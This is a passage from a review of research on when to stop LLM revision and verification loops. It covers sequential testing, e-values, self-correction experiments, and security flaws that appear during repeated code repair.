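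Iyengar then compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. On MATH-500, the vote accepted more right answers (95.5% against 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% against 50.7%), and the share of tasks that ended with a right answer hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final success by up to 4.8 percentage points. Extra calls lower the precision a loop can reach if they increase wrong acceptances proportionally more than right ones. A team can test this on a small labelled sample before adding more calls. For shared blind spots, Han prefers a different kind of check, such as a model from another family or an outside check.

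Outside checks also have false accepts, and the rate depends on which model wrote the work. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with tests, and HumanEval+ adds stricter tests. Iyengar reports that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A team that switches to a stronger model for writing therefore has to measure the false-accept rate again, even if the tests stay the same.

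### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A loop can add up the evidence from every round instead of stopping at the first favourable verdict. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for this in the 1940s. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies it to debates between several models.

The test compares two hypotheses. Under H₀ the agents have not converged and another round is justified, and under H₁ they have converged. After round *r*, a judge gives a consensus score *s*ᵣ between 0 and 1. The developer uses earlier debates to estimate how likely each score is under the two hypotheses, *f*₀(*s*) and *f*₁(*s*). The test then keeps a running log-likelihood ratio, which starts at zero:

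Λ = log[*f*₁(*s*₁)/*f*₀(*s*₁)] + log[*f*₁(*s*₂)/*f*₀(*s*₂)] + …

A score that is more likely under convergence raises the total, and a score that is less likely lowers it. The debate ends with a finding of consensus when Λ reaches an upper boundary *A*, and with a finding of no consensus when it reaches a lower boundary *B*:

*A* = log((1 − β)/α)  *B* = log(β/(1 − α))

Here α is the target rate for declaring a consensus when there is none, and β is the target rate for missing a consensus that exists. If both are 5%, *A* = log 19 ≈ 2.94 and *B* ≈ −2.94, so the test stops once the scores are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Morandi adds a cap of eight rounds and labels any debate that reaches it a best effort rather than a consensus.

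In Morandi's numerical example, consensus scores average 0.67 when the agents have converged and 0.37 when they haven't. A first-round score of 0.85 is about 111 times as likely if the agents have converged as if they haven't. It adds log 111 ≈ 4.71 to the total, bringing it above the stopping threshold of 2.94, so the debate stops after one round. A first-round score of 0.20 adds −3.93 and also ends the debate, but with a finding of no consensus. A score of 0.60 adds only about 0.89, so a debate that scored 0.60 every round would stop in round 4.

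The expected number of rounds is roughly the distance to the boundary divided by the average evidence per round. When the two score distributions are nearly identical, each round adds almost no evidence, and the total fluctuates until the debate reaches its cap.

In Morandi's simulations, Wald's test needed 2.38 rounds on average and identified the true hypothesis 98.3% of the time. A rule that stopped at the first score of 0.85 or more was right 79.5% of the time, and a convergence test on successive scores did no better than chance. The comparison favours Wald's test because the simulated scores came from the same distributions that the test used. The simulated rounds were also independent, whereas agents in a real debate have read each other's earlier answers. When Morandi made successive scores strongly correlated, the rate of false consensus rose from 1.5% to 6.5%, slightly above the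 5% target.

### Morandi's experiment with real debates

Morandi then ran the test on 200 questions each from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The debaters were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the consensus. For each benchmark, Morandi estimated the score distributions from 40 separate questions with known answers, using debates that ended with the right answer for *f*₁ and debates that ended with a wrong one for *f*₀. The hypotheses in this experiment were therefore useful and unhelpful convergence, rather than convergence and no convergence.

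| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One-round vote | 99.0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| GSM8K | Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| GSM8K | Wald's test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | One-round vote | 94.4% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MMLU | Five fixed rounds | 93.8% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| MMLU | Wald's test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, Wald's test cut the number of calls by a factor of 3.7 compared with five fixed rounds. Accuracy was two points lower, which is within the sampling error of about 4.4 points. On MMLU, 99.5% of the questions reached the cap, and the test used about twice as many calls as the fixed debate.

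The calibration data explain the difference. On GSM8K, the judge's consensus score averaged 0.85 when the final answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong. On MMLU the averages were 0.93 and 0.95, so the score carried no information about correctness, as the agents agreed on an option whether or not it was right. A developer could have seen this in the 40 calibration questions and avoided the expensive run. Morandi considers this the main practical use of the method.

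The saving on GSM8K is weaker evidence for the test than it appears, because a single round of voting matched the accuracy of five rounds of debate on both benchmarks. The test mostly cut debate that wasn't improving accuracy, and a single vote used even less compute. The estimate of *f*₀ is also fragile, because the 40 calibration questions would produce fewer than one wrong debate on average if they were as easy as the test questions.

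Even when its assumptions hold, Wald's test controls only the error in choosing between the two hypotheses. If H₁ means that the agents have converged, stopping a debate at a wrong consensus counts as a correct decision. Fitting the distributions to labelled answers, as Morandi did, ties the hypotheses more closely to whether answers are correct, but the guarantee then depends on new questions producing the same pattern of scores as the labelled ones.

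### Why checking the data after every round breaks an ordinary test

Wald designed his test for data that arrive one observation at a time. Ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals have a guaranteed error rate only if the analyst fixes the sample size before seeing the data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that this guarantee fails under optional stopping, when the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop.

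Suppose a model answers the same question many times and is equally likely to answer A or B. A developer tests whether A is more common, using a test with a false positive rate of at most 5%. If the developer runs the test once, after 20 answers, a positive result requires at least 15 As, which occur by chance 2.1% of the time. If the developer instead runs the test after every answer and stops at the first positive result, it is enough for A to be all of the first five answers, seven of the first eight, or nine of the first 11. The chance of a false positive within 20 answers is then 9.9%, and it keeps growing if the developer continues.

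Each look at the data is valid on its own, but the developer acts on the first look that favours A. The same problem arises when a judge has 20 chances to accept a wrong draft. The total chance of error grows more slowly here because successive looks share most of their data.

Anytime-valid methods give a guarantee that covers all the looks at the data together. The main tool is the e-value, which measures evidence as the winnings from a bet. The developer starts with 1 unit and, before each answer, bets half of the current amount that it will be A. An A multiplies the amount by 1.5 and a B multiplies it by 0.5. If A and B are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so no stopping plan can raise the expected amount above 1.

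That limit controls the error rate. If the amount could reach 20 with a probability above 5%, a developer who stopped there would expect to hold more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit, which is impossible. So the developer can check the amount after every answer, declare A the more common answer when it reaches 20, and still be wrong at most 5% of the time. This result is called Ville's inequality. The decision takes longer, since the bet needs eight As in a row instead of five.

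Wald's likelihood ratio is a bet of the same kind. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that an e-value test built from likelihood ratios is equivalent to Wald's test with the lower boundary removed. Confidence sequences extend the idea from tests to estimates. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a confidence sequence as a series of confidence sets that keeps its stated coverage at all times. An evaluator can therefore watch a model's benchmark score and stop when the estimate is precise enough.

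### Anytime-valid stopping for language models

Several researchers have used these methods to decide how many answers to sample before taking a majority vote. The number is usually fixed, often at 40 or 64. *ConSol* (2025) instead uses a version of Wald's test to stop when one answer is clearly ahead. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses the bet described above to certify that an answer chosen in advance is the model's most common one. It also has to rule out a more common answer that hasn't yet appeared, so it compares a lower bound on the chosen answer's frequency with an upper bound on the frequency of any unseen answer.

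Ota and colleagues state that this guarantee is distinct from correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the method will certify that answer, and more samples will strengthen the certificate. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that voting removes random variation but not systematic bias, so agreement can't replace calibration on labelled examples. The certificates also assume independent samples. Answers that continue from the same opening steps are correlated, and *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) warns that a certificate may then be valid for a different quantity from the one the user cares about.

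Some designs limit the damage a bad model of quality can do. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model, which scores the quality of answers, only to decide how much to bet. A poor reward model makes the test slower but does not invalidate it. The test still certifies only that the model being tested gives a particular answer more than half the time.

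*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential testing to the decision to abandon a run. The method monitors a judge's scores while an agent works and ends runs that are likely to fail, while limiting the rate of false alarms, in which it ends a run that would have succeeded. With the permitted false-alarm rate set at 40% on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a plain threshold on the judge's score caught 84% of failing runs but also ended 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% and ended 31%. A threshold on calibrated scores also exceeded the permitted rate, because calibration at each step does not control the chance of crossing the threshold at some point in a long run. On a mathematics benchmark, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens but kept only 86% of the agent's original accuracy.

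*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* limits false accepts directly, using a log of earlier runs with known outcomes. In each round, the method groups the new draft's recent scores with those of drafts known to be wrong. It then divides a total weight of 1 among all the drafts, giving more to those with more promising scores. The e-value is the new draft's weight multiplied by the number of drafts in the group. With 99 known wrong drafts and a weight of 0.30 on the new one, it is 100 × 0.30 = 30. If the new draft is also wrong, its scores resemble the others, so its e-value averages at most 1.

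The method then divides the permitted error across the rounds. With 30 rounds, equal shares and a target of 10%, a single draft needs an e-value of 30/0.10 = 300 to pass. A group of 100 can produce an e-value of at most 100, so no draft could pass at that threshold. The method therefore uses a second set of labelled runs to relax the threshold while keeping the guarantee. In a simulation where the judge's scores gradually drifted from the truth over 50 rounds, the false-accept rate was 8.2% against a target of 10%. The guarantee holds however the writer responds to earlier verdicts, but it requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the logged ones, so a team that changes its writer or judge would need new labels.

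A loop that improves a program must decide in each round whether any of several edited versions is better than the current one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, score the versions on a fixed set of tasks in random order and use confidence sequences to stop when a version meets the required improvement or when none can. In six recorded loops in which a small model rewrote its own instructions, the method read 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decision. A variant of the method that assumed only the highest and lowest possible values for unread scores had to read 39.9%. The permitted error is divided among the rounds, so a loop that allows 5% over ten equal rounds can allow only 0.5% in each. The guarantee covers only the fixed tasks, although the accepted edits also improved accuracy on new ones.

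A person can use the same arithmetic to check a model's claim. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each passed check, divides it by the highest probability with which that check would pass a false claim. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. If every check would catch a false claim at least half the time, each pass at least doubles the value. Five passes bring it to at least 32, above the 20 needed to limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. That limit holds however the model adapts its answers.

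## Experiments on whether more rounds help

Whether another round helps depends mainly on where the criticism comes from. When a language model is the only critic, revision has improved writing but has often lowered accuracy on questions with a single right answer. When a compiler or test suite finds the faults, the share of work that passes rises with each of the first few rounds. This rise is partly due to how researchers measure success, because most of them count a piece of work as finished once it passes and don't check it again.

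### Self-revision in 2022 and 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write a draft, list specific faults in it and rewrite it. The prompt for each rewrite included all the earlier drafts and criticism. The loop ended after a fixed number of rounds (at most four), or earlier if the model's feedback contained a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The researchers compared first drafts with revised ones on seven tasks. The table gives GPT-4's results on five of them.

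| Task | Measure | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | Concepts covered (%) | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | Programs improved (%) | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved (%) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference scores come from direct comparisons of the two versions, so the revised dialogue reply won about three times in four. Later rounds added less than the first. Averaged over three models, the score for making programs faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 in the second and 28.8 in the third. In the acronym task, a revision could improve one quality and damage another, so the loop scored each quality separately and used the scores to choose which draft to return.

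Mathematics scores barely improved because the models rarely detected their own mistakes. About 25% of ChatGPT's first answers were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of all answers, so it must have found no error in at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, scores improved by more than five points.

Bai and colleagues had already measured the effect of repeated revision in 2022, when they used a model's rewritten answers as training data. They ran four rounds of revision on every prompt. A separate model trained on human preferences rated the answers less harmful but also less helpful after each round. From reading samples, the researchers found that the first revision removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warned that high preference scores are less well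 calibrated. A stopping rule based only on harmlessness would have used all four rounds, even though the first draft scored highest on helpfulness.

### Oracle stopping behind the early gains

Other early work also reported that self-revision improved reasoning, with gains of about 7 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced these gains to oracle stopping. The earlier experiments had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched, so a revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loops with and without oracle stopping, for up to two rounds.

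| Model and benchmark | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | With oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Oracle stopping can produce a large gain without any reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a program started with GPT-3.5's answers and replaced each wrong answer with a randomly chosen option it hadn't tried. It would correct a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

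Without access to the correct answers, no model in the study finished two rounds above its starting accuracy. Llama 2, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions for most benchmarks and 100 for HotpotQA, so its decline on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. Reitich used the published loss of the first eight to show how a total can hide repairs and losses. The prompt's wording affected the size of the loss. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points on GSM8K in the first round when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only 0.5 when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

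Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which experiments had overstated the benefit of revision. First, some used a weak initial prompt. In the required-concepts task from *Self-Refine*, the instructions for revision were more informative than those for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, a single draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%. Second, some compared revision with methods that generated fewer responses. With nine responses each on GSM8K, two rounds of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over independent answers reached 88.2%.

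### Self-revision with newer models

Reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, still have this problem. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran one round of several self-correction methods on four models and counted repairs and losses separately. The table shows the results for one method, Self-Refine, on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. All figures are percentages of the puzzles.

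| Model | Right before | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38.8 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 27.6 | 11.2 | 33.7 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 52.0 |

The o3-mini row shows how hard it is to improve a strong first draft. The model corrected about 85% of its wrong answers and changed 13% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it started with so many more right answers that the gains and losses cancelled out. DeepSeek-R1 changed almost half of its right answers to wrong ones. Across five tasks, the same method lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score from 69% to 61% and o3-mini's from 73% to 70%, but raised GPT-4o's from 34% to 36%.

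Rahmani and colleagues have the model write a structured description of the problem, with its variables and constraints, instead of criticising its answer. The model then solves the problem again with that description in the prompt. This raised average accuracy for all four models, from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o but only from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The smaller gains are uncertain because two of the five tasks have only 30 competition problems each, so a single problem changes that task's score by 3.3 percentage points.

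Other researchers train models to correct themselves. Rahmani and colleagues describe S²R, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to check and correct its work as it answers, and STaSC, which repeatedly fine-tunes small models on data they generated. Such training may change both rates in the two-rate model, so evaluators still have to count correct answers that become wrong as well as wrong answers that become right.

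In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 116 recent programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. The researchers scored the programs with hidden tests before and after review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Right before | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after | Cost per task |
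|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 | $0.38 |

Claude's drafts included 106 correct programs and only ten wrong ones, so to raise the total, a reviewer had to fix wrong programs at more than ten times the rate at which it broke correct ones. GPT-5.5 fixed wrong programs at only about two and a half times the rate at which it broke correct ones. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the total rose from 83 to 104, but Claude alone solved 106 at about half the cost.

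The loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude is based on only 16 problems whose outcome changed, and it is barely statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The two models also differ in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from that of a stronger first draft. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude may already have caught most of the errors a reviewer could find by reading, since it spent more than twice as long on its first draft.

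### Why revision makes good work worse

Revisions often fail because the feedback is wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 revisions that failed to improve a program or a mathematical solution. The feedback suggested the wrong fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. Only 6% failed because the model mishandled good feedback. Bai and colleagues also found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For their larger models, revisions written without a critique were almost as harmless as those written with one.

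Asking a model to check its answer can also lead it to change that answer. Huang and colleagues argue that feedback acts as an extra prompt, so the model's next answer depends on the criticism as well as the question. If the criticism adds no useful information, it can only distract the model. They use this to explain the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant and a model asked to reconsider may choose one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

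Drafts also tend to grow in scope. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which neither analysis tools nor experts had found security flaws. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row, using four kinds of prompt. With prompts for new features, a function that checked login tokens gained a cache in round 1, support for several protocols in round 3, permanent storage in round 6, password recovery in round 8 and multi-factor login in round 10. Each addition introduced a new weakness. Across the experiment, a 10% increase in complexity was associated with a 14.3% increase in the number of flaws. Prompts for better security had a similar effect, because the model added layers of encryption and validation that did not work together properly.

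In that experiment every prompt asked for a change, so the model had no easy way to leave a sound program alone. Xiang and colleagues did let the reviewer return the original draft, but it had to write out a final program to do so, and they did not ask it to decide first whether a change was necessary. In the cases they read, harmful reviews often replaced a working design. For example, GPT-5.5 replaced a sorted-list program that passed the tests with one that used a different data structure and failed. Helpful reviews usually kept the structure and repaired one fault. The researchers based this pattern on their reading of selected cases and did not count rewrites. They suggest telling the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes any code, and to keep the draft's structure when in doubt.

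### Repair loops with compilers and tests

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional repair adds when a compiler or test suite supplies the feedback, so the model doesn't have to guess whether a program runs. They tested four existing tools and a simple prompting loop, each with three low-cost models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini), on code generation, test generation and code translation. Whenever a program failed, the model received the errors and tried to repair it, up to ten times.

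The table gives the percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step, averaged across the models. One tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without the tests in its first prompt.

| Repair | Simple prompting, test generation | CASCADE, test generation | INTERVENOR, code generation | OpenCodeInterpreter, tests shown | OpenCodeInterpreter, tests hidden | LDB, code translation |
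|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266.7 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 871.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
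| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after five to seven. Still, capping the simple prompting loop at three repairs would have lost about a fifth of the tasks it completed with ten. This is a rough estimate from compounding the loop's average increases.

The two OpenCodeInterpreter columns show that some of the apparent benefit of repair comes from supplying information the first prompt left out. The first repair added 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, but multiplied the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when it didn't, because the model learned from the failures what the tests required. Huang and colleagues had already found the same effect in self-revision, where a better first prompt removed the apparent benefit of further rounds.

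The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. In code translation, Qwen3.5 completed about 30% of tasks on the first attempt and Gemma 4 about 85%, but both curves levelled off at about the same step. Kiecker and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and they note that more capable models may need fewer repairs.

A task that passes leaves the loop, so no later repair can spoil it and the completion curve can't fall. Oracle stopping protected right answers in the same way in the early self-revision experiments, but it used an answer key instead of a test suite. A deployed system can have a test suite, so the curve is a fair measure of how much work passes by each step. It doesn't show whether the passing programs are correct in ways the tests don't cover, or whether further edits would have damaged them.

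### Faults that remain after the check passes

Programs that run can still give wrong answers. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five models translate puzzles and reasoning problems into logic programs. A solver ran each program and returned its output. The model that wrote the program then judged from that output whether to revise the program or accept the result and end the loop.

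Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, but most of the errors it removed were ones the solver could report. On three sets of puzzles, revision by the four reasoning models cut the number of programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18. The number that ran but returned a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127, probably because fixing the syntax exposed mistakes in the logic.

Ishay and Lee also found that 5.1% of the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro approved were wrong, compared with 8.8% to 13.9% for the three other reasoning models and 37.3% for DeepSeek V3, the only model in the group without reasoning training. Gemini approved 989 of its 1,000 results, of which 50 were wrong. Since only 11 problems ended without approval, at least four-fifths of its failures were wrong answers it had approved.

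Security flaws are harder still to detect, because a program can pass all its tests and still be open to attack. In the experiment by Shukla and colleagues, programs averaged 2.1 flaws in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Prompts asking for new features produced 158 distinct flaws, compared with 124 for prompts asking for speed, 67 for those asking for unspecified improvements and 38 for those asking for better security.

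These figures come from only ten starting programs. None had known flaws, so the count could only rise, which biases the experiment towards showing decline. The paper's headline figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, also can't use the original programs as its baseline, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* that running a security scanner after every round and rejecting any change that adds a flaw can make hidden damage more common. They first ran 96 revision chains with GPT-4o without this check. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start, and the rate was still 28.6% when the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security.

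They then looked for damage that a scanner misses, such as a deleted input check or weaker error handling. This occurred in 12.5% of chains without a gate and 20.8% of chains with one. Scanners detect known patterns of bad code, and a missing protective function may not match any of them. A language model counted these flaws, so the rates depend on its judgement.

Chen, Bian and colleagues reduced the hidden damage to 2.1% with a stricter gate. Before each round, their system lists the functions and checks that protect the program. It accepts a change only if the tests pass, the scanner finds no new flaws, the change in length stays within a limit, and the listed functions and checks are still there. If repeated attempts fail, the system keeps the previous version. They also report that the number of vulnerabilities never rose between rounds, but this follows from the design because the gate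 rejects any version in which the scanner finds more.

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services. The Checkov scanner tested each version and returned its findings to the model, which had up to five attempts at repair. In 13.8% of runs by a broad count, and 3.3% by a strict one, the files failed at least one security check that they had previously passed.

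The gap comes from files that define several resources. Suppose a file defines two encrypted storage buckets and a repair leaves one unencrypted. The strict count excludes this loss because the encryption check still passes for the other bucket. The broad count includes it, but also includes files where one bucket was unencrypted both before and after the repair. Agyekum and Santos treat 3.3% as the defensible figure. Since the strict count misses some real losses and the broad count includes some false ones, the true rate probably lies between them.

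Larger rewrites carried more risk. Repairs that lost a check by the broad count changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. In 79% of cases, the model had added, removed or renamed whole resources. About 37% of the lost checks passed again later in the same run, usually after the next repair, so stopping immediately after a loss can leave in a flaw that another round would have fixed.

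A stopping rule can guard against such losses by testing old requirements as well as new ones. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) stops a loop early only when the targeted security test passes and the full set of functional tests shows no new failure. If the first repair fails, the model gets more of the surrounding code and one more attempt. This rule protects the functions covered by the tests, but it doesn't rerun all the other security tests.

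### Reading results by round

Papers on this kind of configuration repair usually report the best result so far, which can't fall even if the latest version is worse. Agyekum and Santos therefore also report the average share of security checks that passed in each round.

| Repairs so far | Runs with results | Average checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
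| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% |

They recommend stopping after three repairs, because the fourth raises the average by only 0.3 points and the fifth lowers it. But each row covers a different set of runs. The number of runs rises at first because some early versions were too broken to scan, and it falls later because runs leave once they pass every check.

This selection can lower the average even when no file gets worse. Suppose 100 files are in the loop. 40 pass every check and 60 pass 70% of them, so the average is 82%. The 40 perfect files then leave, and the next repair raises each of the others to 75%. The reported average falls by seven points even though every remaining file has improved. The drop after the fifth repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair did harm. Agyekum and Santos avoided this problem when they counted lost checks, because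 they followed the same file from one round to the next.

In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, Dixit (2026) tested an agent that edits and analyses images, with a second model judging whether each attempt had succeeded. Cumulative success rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. Some of these successes may be false accepts by the judge. The figures are also inconsistent, because a rise from 62% to 79% means that about 45% of the initial failures later succeeded, but Dixit reports correction rates of only 25% to 33%.

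To find out whether extra rounds do harm, an experiment has to keep revising work that has already passed, score every draft with tests the loop never uses, and count repairs and losses separately. Huang and colleagues came close to meeting these requirements for self-revision, but ran only two rounds. Xiang and colleagues counted repairs and losses with hidden tests, but ran only one round. Kiecker and colleagues allowed ten repairs, but stopped each task the first time the work passed.

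The three studies that followed repairs over several rounds all found that the gains flatten after about three or four attempts. This doesn't establish a general limit, because gains flatten in the same way whenever the easier tasks pass first and are no longer retried. If each repair fixes a solvable task with probability 0.6, three repairs fix about 94% of such tasks. If the probability is 0.3, three repairs fix only 66%, and reaching 94% takes eight. A team choosing a maximum number of rounds therefore needs to measure the repair rate on its own work.

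## Experiments that compare stopping rules on the same drafts

A language model rarely writes the same draft twice, so if a developer runs a loop once with a cap of three rounds and again with a convergence test, any difference in quality may come from the drafts rather than the rule. A replay avoids this problem. The developer runs the loop once to its maximum length, saves every draft, and works out where each rule would have stopped. The flood-pump table was a small replay that applied four rules to the same five drafts.

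A replay is also cheaper, since the developer pays to generate the drafts only once. But it works only for rules that decide when to stop or which draft to return. A rule that rejects a bad revision changes the draft that the writer works on next, so testing it requires new runs.

### A convergence test against a simple counter

Shrivastava used this design on questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote, critiqued and judged the drafts, and every question ran for six rounds. The judge scored each draft from 0 to 1 on measures such as relevance and faithfulness to the passages. Shrivastava tuned the convergence test on 20 questions and compared the rules on 60 others. The test requires a second small distance before stopping because distances shrank on average but fell steadily in only about 5% of runs.

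The token counts include the judge's tokens only for stopping rules that use the judge's scores. They exclude judging done only to measure the results.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Score compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Cap of three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Convergence test | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
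| All signals, including the judge's score | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Oracle choice of draft | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The convergence test saved 38% of the tokens with almost no change in the average score. But the judge's scores were noisy, and Shrivastava could not rule out a loss of 0.02 or more.

On these questions, a plain cap of three rounds saved more tokens than the convergence test at the same quality. The test compares the meaning of successive drafts and needs two small distances in a row, so it can't stop before round 3. Because 80% of all the distances were below the threshold, it behaved much like a cap of three or four rounds.

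Returning the first draft used the least computation and scored highest of the practical rules. Shrivastava notes that HotpotQA answers are short and often need only one draft, so longer writing tasks might benefit more from revision.

The version with all the signals also stops when the judge's score fails to rise. It averaged only 2.4 rounds but used more than twice as many tokens as six rounds without a judge, at about 10,600 tokens a round compared with 1,850. The extra tokens did not improve quality, even though the judge was given the correct answer, which a deployed judge would not have.

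When a drop in the score ends the loop, this rule still returns the latest draft, even though it has already scored the previous draft higher.

### Finding the best draft

The oracle in the table chooses the highest-scoring of the six drafts for each question. Its average score was 0.785, compared with 0.700 for the first draft and 0.670 for the sixth. Shrivastava's abstract reports a gap of 0.115 over every practical rule, but the gap over the best practical rule, returning the first draft, is 0.085. Some of the gap is noise, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate quality.

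Shrivastava concludes that stopping early to save tokens is easy, but finding the best round remains an open problem. A convergence test can't find the best round, because drafts 3 and 4 can be similar even if draft 1 was better than both.

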